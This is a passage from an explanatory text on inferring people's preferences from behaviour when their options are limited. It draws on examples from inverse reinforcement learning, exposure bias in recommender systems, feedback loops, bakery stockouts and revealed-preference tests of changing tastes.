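- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this walk whatever the reward.
- At every step he wants only to take exactly the step he takes, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to arrive late, loves grass and always does the opposite of what would serve his goals.

A rule that prefers simple explanations favors the empty descriptions over realistic ones and cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for "he wants nothing" needs little more than the behavior itself, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant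 numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The last description is the first one with the signs reversed in both the planner and the reward, which adds almost nothing to the program.

The claim that realistic accounts are complex is less firm than the rest of this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by examples. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, but reversing the signs requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little length. Watching the man in more environments does not rule out the reversed description, which predicts the same behavior in all of them. Two environments can therefore determine a reward only if we already know how the person plans.

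People nonetheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions. The logit formula with a positive $\beta$ is one, since it rules out the possibility that a person systematically does the opposite of what they want.

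A limit on someone's options is usually easier to establish than a limit on their rationality, because an observer can look for an obstacle such as a fence but can't inspect the person's planning in the same way. The peanut shopper is a borderline case, because one could say either that the pack she overlooked was not among her options or that she planned badly.

### Rewards that vary over time

Most of these methods assume one reward function for the whole record, so a change in preferences would distort the estimate without being visible in it. Some recent work lets the reward change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a fixed step size, so new observations keep their influence however long the record gets. In the simplest version, each observation moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward the observed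 value. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate covers about half the distance to a suddenly changed preference in seven observations. The drawback is that the estimate never settles completely, even when preferences stay the same.

Letting the reward differ at every step makes the ambiguity much worse, because there is more to estimate from the same walks. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the ambiguity by assuming that the reward switches only a few times, or that the rewards at different times depend on the same few features. It lists "changing preferences, environmental conditions, or task requirements" as reasons a reward might vary. Treating all of these as changes in reward is convenient for predicting behavior, but the same term then represents both changes in what the person wants and changes in what they can do, such as a new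 fence blocking their route.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with a person whose behavior changes because she is still learning. It notes that earlier methods for imperfect decision-makers assumed a fixed way of acting. Someone new to the neighborhood may walk around the lawn for a month before finding a gate in the fence and starting to cut across. Her route changes although her preferences have not, and a method that allows only the reward to vary would wrongly attribute the change to a new preference for walking on grass.

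If a fence blocks the grass from May to August, a model in which preferences rarely change can still fit the walks with two changes in preference, one away from grass and one back to it. An analyst would have no reason to doubt the model from the walks alone, but if she knew when the fence went up and came down, she would notice that those dates match the supposed changes.

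## Learning from recommender logs when the system chose what was shown

A recommender system chooses what to show each person based on its own estimate of her taste. This makes the problem harder than in the baker's case, where late deliveries kept customers from buying rye but the supplier's schedule did not depend on how much they liked it. If a video app estimates that a user has little interest in gardening, it rarely shows her gardening videos, so its log contains few gardening clicks from her even if the estimate was wrong.

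Exposure is the fact that a system showed an item to a user, whether or not she noticed it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe a common model of how it enters the data:

$$\text{click}=\text{exposure}\times\text{relevance}$$

Each term is 0 or 1, so a click means that the user saw the item and wanted it. A missing click is ambiguous, because she may have seen the item and not wanted it, or she may never have seen it. If she never saw it, the log doesn't show whether she would have wanted it.

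The ambiguity carries over into any model a company trains on the log. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual situation, known as exposure bias. The training data cover only items an earlier version of the system chose to show, but the new version has to score a much wider range.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Suppose an app shows one video per visit. Over 100 visits, it shows a user 90 cooking videos and 10 gardening videos, and she clicks on half of each. The log contains 45 cooking clicks and 5 gardening clicks, so someone who simply counted clicks would conclude that she likes cooking nine times as much as gardening.

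Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the count by dividing each click by the probability that the app would show that item, which statisticians call its propensity.

| Topic | Showings | Clicks | Chance of exposure | Clicks ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 90 | 45 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Gardening | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |

The last column estimates how often she would click in 100 visits if the app showed her nothing but that topic.

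Dividing clicks by showings would have worked just as well here, but it stops working when the app shows a topic mainly to the people who like it. For example, among 100 users, 50 might be gardeners who would click on a gardening video 90% of the time, while the other 50 would click 10% of the time. The app can usually tell which users are gardeners, and it shows the video to 90% of them and 10% of the others.

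| Users | See the video | Click | Clicks ÷ chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gardeners | 45 | 40.5 | 45 |
| 50 others | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All 100 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

Of the people who see the gardening video, 82% click, but only 50% would if everyone saw it. The weighted estimate, 50%, is the correct one for all users. If the app had picked viewers at random the year before, the click rate would have risen from 50% to 82%, and an analyst could easily report a surge of interest in gardening when only the targeting had improved.

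Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommender systems from medical statistics, where researchers face the same problem when doctors choose which patients get a drug. For $n$ pairs of a user and an item, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{observed pairs}}\frac{\delta_i}{P_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the quantity of interest, such as a click or a prediction error, and $P_i$ is the chance of observing pair $i$. It is right on average because a pair that appears in the data one time in ten counts ten times when it does appear.

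Schnabel and colleagues tested the formula on a complete set of film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with good ratings more likely to appear, as happens when people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Then they scored two sets of predictions. The first gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The revealed ratings alone gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better because so few one-star ratings had been revealed. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

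### Where weighting fails

If the app never shows gardening videos, their chance of exposure is zero and there are no clicks for the formula to weight. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every user has some chance of being shown every item. An app that shows only its highest-ranked items violates this assumption for nearly everything in its catalog.

Rarely shown items are also a problem because their estimates are noisy. If the user happens to click on three of the ten gardening videos instead of five, the estimate is 30 instead of 50, and if she clicks on seven, it is 70. If the app had shown her only one in 100 visits, the estimate would be either 0 or 100. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) reduces the noise by limiting the size of the weights. With a limit of five, her five gardening clicks would count as 25, so the estimate would be steadier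 but too low.

The analyst also has to know the probability that each item was shown. A company that randomizes part of its feed can record these probabilities, but otherwise someone has to estimate them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this an open problem for exposure bias. Rough estimates can still help. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that suggest papers to cite or people to befriend. It shows that, under simplifying assumptions, weighting beats raw counts as long as the estimated probability is between $\pi/(2-\pi)$ and 1, where $\pi$ is the true probability. Overestimating is therefore safer than underestimating. For gardening, with a true probability of 10%, the lower limit is about 5.3%. At an estimate of 5%, her 5 clicks would count as 100, which is further from the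 correct 50 than the raw count of 5.

If the log lists everything on the screen each time the user made a choice, an analyst doesn't need the probabilities and can use the items on the screen as the choice set in the logit formula, as the baker did with her hourly stock records. Çapan, Bozal and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops*, simulated a user who is shown two of five options at a time. When the system included the third-best option in every pair, a model that ignored what was on the screen overestimated how much the user liked that option, while a model that took account of the pairs did not. The simulated user looks at both options and always picks one, but a real user may scroll past a video without noticing it, so even a perfect record of the screen can leave the same problem as with the seeded loaf.

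### Retraining on the system's own clicks

Most recommenders retrain regularly on the clicks their own recommendations produced, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the video app divides the next 100 visits in proportion to raw clicks. Cooking got 45 clicks and gardening got 5, so the app again shows cooking 90 times and gardening 10 times, although the user likes the two equally. This split persists only on average. Chance changes it from round to round, and if gardening ever gets no clicks in a round, the app never shows it again. An app that always shows the topic with more clicks stops showing gardening after one round.

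The gap widens if people click on one topic more often than another, or are more likely to notice it. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a machine-learning researcher has a 90% chance of coming across a relevant paper in her own field and a 60% chance of coming across one in physics. She cites 80% of those she sees in either field. Her overall chance of citing is therefore 72% for machine learning and 48% for physics, a ratio $c$ of 1.5. Gupta and colleagues prove that if a large system recommends papers in proportion to the citations from the previous round, machine learning's share of the recommendations after $t$ rounds approaches

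$$1-\frac{1}{1+c^{\,t}}.$$

The share is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. By then the system has almost stopped recommending physics, which she finds just as relevant.

If the system corrects for her chance of coming across each paper, $c$ becomes the ratio of her interest in the two fields, which is 1 here, so the split stays even. The correction does less when she is more interested in one field. If she would cite 80% of the machine-learning papers she sees and 60% of the physics papers, $c$ is 4/3, and physics still falls to about 5% after ten rounds, because the number of citations also depends on how many papers the system recommended from each field. Also dividing each field's citations by the number of papers recommended from it would hold the split at 57 to 43, in line with her interest.

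Gupta and colleagues also ran the loop with 410 real papers and simulated readers, giving each paper 20 recommendations per round. The share of recommendations from a paper's own field kept rising without a correction and stayed stable with one. The system had to learn the exposure probabilities from the citations, which requires an assumption that separates exposure from interest. They assumed that exposure depends on the fields of the two papers and interest depends on their text. In a larger test with simulated citations, the learned probabilities were off by 19% on average, and the share of predicted citations that were correct rose from 67% to 83%. But the simulation followed the same assumption as the method. If real authors avoid citing physics papers for a reason that the text does not capture, the method will attribute the missing citations to a lack of exposure.

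Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied how such a loop affects the recorded tastes of individual users. They started with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender gave each simulated user a list, the user picked from it, and the recommender was retrained on the enlarged record. They then compared the mix of genres in each user's record with the mix at the start.

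With all three recommendation methods tested, the records drifted further from the starting mix as the rounds went on. Men had supplied three quarters of the original ratings, and the women's records drifted more than the men's. The difference between the two groups' records shrank sharply, so to someone who had only the records, men's and women's tastes would appear to converge. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's representation of people's preferences changed, not the preferences themselves. The simulated users had no preferences that could change, because they picked films only by their position on the list. The simulation shows that a record can drift without any change in preferences, but it is a poor guide to how far records would drift in practice, because real people skip films that don't interest them.

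### A log that missed most of what people read

All of these corrections need a record of what each user saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, checked how complete such a record was for a mobile news app. The audit covers 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026.

For 11,440 of the clicks, the app had logged a list of recommendations for that user on that day. Only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list. If each list had been drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, the figure would have been 9.13%. The difference of about two percentage points is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 4.37), and some of the matches may be coincidence. The data do not show whether the click came before or after the list, or whether the user ever scrolled to the article.

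People found most articles outside the recommendation lists. Headline sections accounted for 65% of clicks, and others came through category tabs, the home feed and the newsrooms' own pages. An analyst who treated the logged lists as a complete record of what people were shown would have to conclude that they had read thousands of articles they had no chance of seeing. Inverse-propensity weighting can't use those clicks. If the company redesigned its headline section, reading habits could change a great deal without any change in the recommendation log. A change in taste would then look like the only explanation.

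The audit also shows that small samples can make people's choices look narrower than they are. The most common category made up 37% of the recommended articles but 69% of the clicked ones. But many users clicked only a few times, and three clicks can cover at most three categories. Park therefore drew a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in size to the user's number of clicks, and compared the two. On a measure of variety that runs from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.288 before this adjustment. Among users with at least five clicks, it was 0.032 afterward. By other measures, clicks remained somewhat more concentrated than recommendations, so people's own selection still seems to have narrowed what they read, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

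### Showing items at random

The most direct remedy is for the system to show some items at random. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a dataset from such an experiment on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For two weeks, the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds without telling them, millions of times in all, and recorded clicks, viewing time and ten other reactions. The app's estimate of a user's taste played no part in selecting these videos, so if people ignore them, it cannot be because the system showed them only to the wrong audience.

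Random exposure can reveal interest in things the system would never have recommended. It works better for groups than for individuals, since each person sees few random videos on any one topic. It also measures current tastes, including any that years of recommendations helped form.

Companies have a reason to keep such experiments small. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that purely random recommendations would reduce viewing on Netflix by 16%. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests varying what people see mainly when the system's estimate of their preferences is uncertain, which is also when their responses are most informative. More randomness does not always improve predictions. In *DPR*, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) mixed more randomly collected ratings of coats into ordinary ones, recommendations improved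 at first and then got worse. They suggest that what a system shows partly follows real trends, such as fashions in clothes, so removing all of the system's influence from the data also removes information about taste.

A model can separate the effect of users' tastes from the effect of recommendations in the rest of the data if a small experiment is used to check it. Counting clicks on recommendations is not enough. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who may have been about to search for a hat anyway.

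Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a choice model to the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. The model gives every title a value for each user, based on what that user has watched, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To estimate the bonus, they assumed that, after accounting for the user, the title and the user's viewing history, the remaining variation in recommendations was as good as random. They then compared the model with an experiment in which Netflix recommended some categories more and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This supports the assumption well but doesn't prove it.

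People are much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than the average user is without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this difference into three parts:

- 51.3% is there before any recommendation, because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more inclined to watch them.
- 41.9% comes from targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks than on the average user.
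- 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on the average user.

Roughly half of the difference, then, would disappear if Netflix stopped recommending the title, even if nobody's taste had changed. The other half can't be attributed to taste alone, because the model infers it from viewing histories that earlier recommendations helped produce. The bonus also combines two effects that the model does not separate, since a recommendation can make someone notice a film and can also lead her to expect that it's good.

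### Bots that copy a person's history

Outside researchers usually can't change what a platform shows. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way around this by creating automated YouTube accounts that copied real people. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history they did the following:

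1. Four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a person's preference as the partisanship of what she watched minus that of what a rule-following bot watched. The bots ended up watching less partisan videos than the people they copied did. If the recommender had been pulling people toward extremes, the bots' videos would have been more partisan. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history.

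This is strong evidence that, at the time, blindly following YouTube's recommendations did not lead to the far right. It is weaker evidence about preference, because the measure includes every difference between a person's viewing and a bot's. Someone who arrives through links from friends will score high, and so will someone who always picks the most partisan video in the sidebar, even though YouTube recommended each video she picked. The bots also start from histories that earlier recommendations may have influenced, so the experiment can't show what these people would have wanted had they never used YouTube. It covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

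Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan content than bots with the same history. They conclude that such bursts signal a change in what people want. The comparison makes the recommender an unlikely cause, but there are explanations other than a change in preference. A person with steady far-right tastes may watch more during an election campaign, or a website she reads may have started linking to a new channel.

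A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. A person who has lost interest in a topic will therefore keep seeing it for a while, and any clicks she makes meanwhile will understate how much she has changed.

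### Asking people about their feeds

Unlike bots, people can report what they would like to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets it predicted people would engage with, for instance by replying to or lingering on them. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

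Everyone saw and judged every tweet, so differences in exposure can't explain differences in their ratings. Participants liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

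A platform that switched from recent tweets to this algorithm could therefore record growing engagement with angry political content from people who say they want less of it. The comparison does not settle whether engagement or stated preference better represents what they want, since people may click on impulse and may also give survey answers they would like to be true. It does show that the two can rank the same tweets differently even when exposure is equal, so correcting a log for exposure does not turn clicks into a record of what people say they want.

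Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds, so over the years the algorithm also affects whose tweets appear in the chronological list of recent tweets. Because they surveyed people about their feeds at a single point in time, they can't tell from their data whether anyone's preferences had changed.

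## Testing whether preferences changed over time

A shop that suspects its customers' tastes have changed can compare older records with newer ones. The simplest tool is a change detector, a program that signals when recent figures differ from earlier ones. If the figures are sales, it will also react to changes in stock.

Suppose that in the first five of the ten days, the baker put out six loaves of walnut bread a day and sold 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. In the next five, she put out three a day and sold 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Average daily sales fall from 3.6 to 2.4, and a detector would date the change to the morning she halved her stock.

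### The range visible in both periods

With three loaves on the shelf, the baker can tell whether demand was zero, one, two, or at least three. With six she can tell more, but a fair comparison has to ignore the extra detail. If she counts every daily total above three in the first period as three, the first period's sales become 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the same as the second's. In both periods, demand was below three on two days out of five.

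The data from the second period don't measure demand above that level. On the last three days, customers may have wanted 3 loaves a day, 4, 5 and 6 loaves as before, or 10 a day. Average demand would then be 2.4, 3.6 or 6.6 loaves a day, compared with at least 3.6 in the first period, so it may have fallen by a third, stayed the same or nearly doubled.

A comparison within the common range does not depend on how the baker decided what to bake, because every day in both periods shows whether demand reached three. The product-limit estimate uses more of the record but assumes she did not set her stock by anticipating demand. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* offers a compromise that limits how much demand may differ between days when she sold out and days when she did not. A looser limit allows a wider range of demand to fit the record.

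Five days in each period are too few to detect much. But suppose customers wanted at least three loaves on 18 of the 30 days when the baker put out six, but on 6 of the 30 days when the baker put out three. The smaller stock can't explain this drop, since at least three loaves were available every day. If demand hadn't changed and the days were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times.

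She could then conclude that demand had fallen, but not yet that preferences had changed. The price may have gone up, or a nearby office may have closed. Or the rye may be arriving on time again, so people who had been settling for walnut bread can buy the rye they wanted.

### A detector that allows for sellouts

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, build a common-range comparison into a rule for ordering stock. They assume that demand can jump or drift at unknown times, and that the shop sees only its sales. The rule works like this:

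1. Start with the largest stock the shop might ever need.
2. After each day, rule out stock levels that are clearly too high because the last units sell too rarely to justify the waste. Stock the highest remaining level the next day.
3. Compare demand over the whole period since the last restart with demand over each recent stretch, looking only at quantities up to the current stock.
4. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, or if no stock level remains, discard the old data and go back to the largest stock.

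Stock never rises between restarts, so every earlier day in the period had at least as much on the shelf as today. All of those days can therefore be compared up to today's stock level.

For the third step, take the $n$ days from the last restart up to yesterday, and let $F_{\text{past}}(y)$ be the share of them on which demand was at most $y$. Let $F_{\text{recent}}(y)$ be the same share for the latest $m$ days, including today. If today's stock is $x$, the method restarts when, for some $m$,

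$$\max_{0\le y\le x}\left|F_{\text{past}}(y)-F_{\text{recent}}(y)\right|>2\sqrt{\ln\frac{2T^2}{\delta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the total number of days and $\delta$ is the chance of error the shop will accept. For goods sold in whole units, the shop must also know whether anyone wanted another unit after a sellout.

Chen and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra cost compared with a shop that always knows the current distribution of demand. If demand changes $S$ times in $T$ days, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{ST\log T}$, so the average extra cost per day shrinks toward zero as the record gets longer. If demand drifts by a total amount $V$, the bound is $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T}$. Apart from the logarithms, no method can improve on these bounds in the worst case, even one that sees all demand.

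These guarantees require a very cautious detector. With a 5% chance of error and a year of daily sales, the threshold on the right-hand side of the condition is never below 0.82. The left-hand side can't reach it that year even if demand changes completely, because the period since the last restart also includes the recent days. The baker's comparison of two months needed far less data because she already knew which date to test.

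The method also can't detect changes in demand that lie wholly above the current stock. If the baker stocks three loaves, and customers on busy days start to want ten instead of five, the comparison gives the same result. This doesn't affect how many loaves she should bake. Whether a fourth loaf is worth baking depends on how often demand exceeds three, not on the size of the excess, and a fifth loaf is no more likely to sell than a fourth. But if she wants to know whether people have come to like walnut bread more, she would miss the change.

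Chen and colleagues tested only the version for fully observed demand, using two datasets. One covers 1,718 days of emergency-department patients with flu-like illness in New York City, as a guide to how many nurses a hospital needs. The other covers 800 days of COVID-19 testing in the United States. On both, the method had the lowest total cost of the six they compared, which included using all past data and using a moving window. The result supports discarding old data after a change, but it does not test the correction for sellouts. The COVID-19 series counts tests carried out, so if tests were scarce, it recorded how many were available, not how many people wanted one. This version of the method would then treat a new shipment as a rise in demand.

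### Whether one ranking can explain the choices

A detector that uses only one product's demand can't distinguish a change in taste from a response to prices. Revealed-preference tests use prices to check whether one fixed preference ranking could explain all of a person's purchases, given what she could afford each time.

Suppose a customer spends $20 a month on bread, and the prices of rye and white swap between one year and the next.

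| | Price of rye | Price of white | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $4 | $2 | 4 rye, 2 white | $20 | $16 |
| Second year | $2 | $4 | 2 rye, 4 white | $20 | $16 |

In the first year she could have bought the second basket and had $4 left for more bread, so she must have preferred the first. In the second year she could have bought the first basket and had $4 left, so she must have preferred the second. If more bread is always better than less, no stable ranking is consistent with both preferences.

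The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of any length in a person's choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982 showed that if a person's purchases obey this rule, some stable ranking explains all of them. The person's actual ranking may still have changed over that time.

Real shoppers often break the rule slightly, so researchers also measure by how much. A common method is to cut every budget by the same percentage, just enough to remove the contradictions, and use the share that remains as the score. This customer scores 0.8, because with $16 to spend she could have afforded the other basket but would have had no money left over.

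An analyst can look for a change by scoring the consistency of choices in two periods, first separately and then together. If each period is consistent alone but the combined record is not, tastes may have shifted between them. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) does this for supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables, with 12 choices per shopper from 2019 and 12 from 2020. It warns that the combined record is more likely to fail simply because more observations give more chances for a contradiction. To check for this, an analyst could repeatedly split the same 24 choices into two groups at random. A drop in the score from the separate years to the combined record would point to a change only if it were larger than the drops from the random splits.

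### The smallest change in taste that fits

A failed test does not show how much tastes changed. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, look for the smallest change that would explain the purchases. They assume that only the taste for one good changes, and write the value of a basket $q$ in period $t$ as

$$u_t(q)=v(q)+\alpha_t q_1,$$

where $v$ is the stable part of the person's preferences, $q_1$ is the amount of the good in question and $\alpha_t$ is the shift in taste for it. If $\lambda_t$ is what an extra dollar is worth to her, she buys as though her tastes were stable and the good cost

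$$\tilde p_t=p_t-\frac{\alpha_t}{\lambda_t}$$

instead of its real price $p_t$. This is called the virtual price. When she likes the good less, $\alpha_t$ is negative and the virtual price is higher.

In the bread example, suppose only her taste for rye changed. If rye had cost $4 in the second year, both baskets would have cost $24. The first basket would have cost more than the second only if rye had cost more than $4, and only then would buying the second not mean she rejected the first. Rye actually cost $2, so her willingness to pay for another loaf of it must have fallen by more than $2.

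Adams and colleagues also prove that a changing taste for one good can explain any record of choices, provided the person buys a different amount of that good in every period, so an explanation based on taste can't fail. The size of the change required can still be informative. Among the shifts $\alpha_t$ that make all the choices consistent, they therefore choose those with the smallest sum of squares.

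They applied the method to tobacco in Britain from 1980 to 2000, when its price rose considerably compared with other everyday goods. Because the survey they used sampled different households each year, they followed a generation, people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, instead of individuals. They divided this generation into those who left school by 15 and those who stayed longer. Within each group, light, moderate and heavy smokers are people at the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending. The method assumes that people keep their places in this order as tastes and prices change.

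Rising incomes were a problem for the test, because a person who can afford much more each year never has to choose between the old basket and the new one. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would buy if it had just enough money to buy what it bought two years earlier. The table shows the estimated share of spending on tobacco at those budgets.

| Smokers | Left school by 15, 1980 | Left school by 15, 2000 | Stayed longer, 1980 | Stayed longer, 2000 |
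|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Higher prices alone could not explain the changes in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, preferences had shifted away from tobacco significantly more for the more educated than for the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not significant, although the two education groups' spending looks very different in the table. When Adams and colleagues also accounted for drinking and left out the light smokers, the education gap was significant only among moderate smokers who drank little.

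Much of this may have been due to new information rather than a change in preferences. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Someone who smokes less after learning this may have valued her health just as much before. Adams and colleagues consider the link between information and taste plausible but did not test it.

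Changed options are a less likely explanation, since cigarettes stayed on sale throughout. But the model includes only prices and budgets as limits. If offices banned smoking earlier than factories did, for example, or if educated smokers became more reluctant to report their spending in a survey, the model would estimate a larger change in taste among people with more education.

### Singles and couples

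*It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) uses revealed preference to test whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. This matters to economists who use single people's purchases to work out who gets what within a household. The data show only what a couple buys together and don't follow anyone into or out of a relationship.

Hubner therefore combines each couple with a single man and a single woman, and asks whether two people with the singles' preferences could have made the couple's purchases while dividing their money efficiently. With three goods and three periods, only 2,996 of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of purchasing patterns pass this test. If couples and singles have the same preferences, some mixture of those 2,996 combinations must reproduce how common each pattern is in both groups.

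| Survey | Couples per test | Singles per test | Tests with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 605 | 463 | 1 of 1 |
| Russia | 252–328 | 212–308 | 2 of 10 |
| Spain | 93–154 | 4–15 | 4 of 10 |

Hubner concludes that all three surveys provide evidence against stable preferences. The Dutch result is clear, but the Russian one is patchy, and the Spanish tests have so few singles that some purchasing patterns may be missing by chance.

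Living together also changes what people can afford. In Hubner's example, two commuters who start sharing a car each pay less for gasoline and have more to spend on other things. This can look like a change in preferences when there was none. The main tests try to avoid this problem by using goods that people mostly consume separately, such as clothing and food. When Hubner tested housing, transport and energy, and allowed for sharing, the evidence was weaker.

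The test could clearly reject the hypothesis even if living with a partner changed no one's preferences, because the hypothesis also requires that people who form couples have the same mix of preferences as those who stay single. This requirement would fail if, for example, people who love eating out were more likely to remain single.

### Slow drift in what people read

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Trait, Not State*, followed individuals for longer. They work at Glasp, a service for highlighting passages on web pages, and studied 405 of its most persistent users, about one in 472. For each reader with enough data, they built a profile from the text highlighted in the first six months. They then mixed pages the reader highlighted later with pages other people highlighted in the same period, and measured how well the profile ranked the reader's own pages above the rest, on a scale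 from 0 to 1.

Comparing the reader's pages with other pages from the same period accounts for one kind of change in the available options. If the web fills up with articles about elections, both sets will include more of them, so the score should not fall just because the supply changed.

In the first month after the six-month window, a reader's own profile scored 0.188 higher than the profiles of readers with similar interests. Among readers with data for both periods, this advantage was just as large 6 to 12 months later, though a loss of up to about 15% can't be ruled out. After two years the estimated loss was 17%, but only 65 readers had enough data, and the true change could be anywhere from a 40% loss to a small gain.

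A second comparison did find some drift. Nakayashiki and Watanabe split each reader's history in half and used each half to predict the last three months. The recent half scored 0.466 and the older half 0.424, a difference of 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.064). The older half therefore scored about 91% as high as the recent one. The score measures how well a profile ranks pages, so the 9% gap does not mean that 9% of a reader's preferences had changed.

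What each user happened to see could explain both the drift and the stability. A reader who starts a new job may receive different newsletters and highlight different pages without ranking the old and new topics any differently. A news feed that keeps showing her the topics she once liked could hide a change in what she would choose from a wider selection. Glasp has no record of what its users saw and passed over. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that about 90% of the profile's advantage remained when they removed every website that appeared in the profile, so the stability doesn't come only from users returning to the same sites. But the same topics could still have reached users through other sites.

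### Missed changes and false alarms

Revealed-preference tests have little power when prices barely vary. If rye stayed at $4 and white at $2, the customer could switch from 4 rye and 2 white to 2 rye and 6 white without failing the test. Both baskets cost $20, so she might be indifferent between them. Hubner gives the small price variation over three consecutive years as one reason some of the Russian and Spanish tests found nothing.

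The result also depends on whether the analyst treats people as choosing between products or between bundles of characteristics. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) tested the food purchases of 2,282 households, allowing past consumption to affect current tastes. Under the assumption that people value foods for measured characteristics such as sugar and sodium, 54.7% of households passed. With each product treated as a separate good, 99.6% did. A household that fails the characteristics test may have changed its preferences, or it may care about something the analyst did not measure, such as taste or texture.

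A wrong choice set can also make stable preferences look unstable. Suppose that in the second year, when rye was cheap, the bakery limited each customer to two loaves a month. The customer could no longer buy her first-year basket of four rye and two white, so her purchases in the two years don't contradict each other. An analyst who knew only the prices would still conclude that she liked rye less than before. Shop data is especially prone to this error because a discounted product can sell out, and the record then shows people buying little of it just when it was cheapest.

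According to Adams and colleagues, economists first developed the idea of a virtual price to describe rationing. A customer who may buy only two loaves acts like one who is free to buy more but faces a higher price, and so does a customer who has stopped liking rye. The virtual price is above $4 in both cases, so calculating it does not reveal the mistake. With a note of the two-loaf limit, the baker would know which explanation was right. She could also lift the limit and see whether the customer went back to buying more rye.

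## When limited options have changed the preference itself

A shortage can hide what people want and also change it. Methods that correct sales for stockouts usually account only for hidden demand, although some people who settled for white may have found that they like it better.

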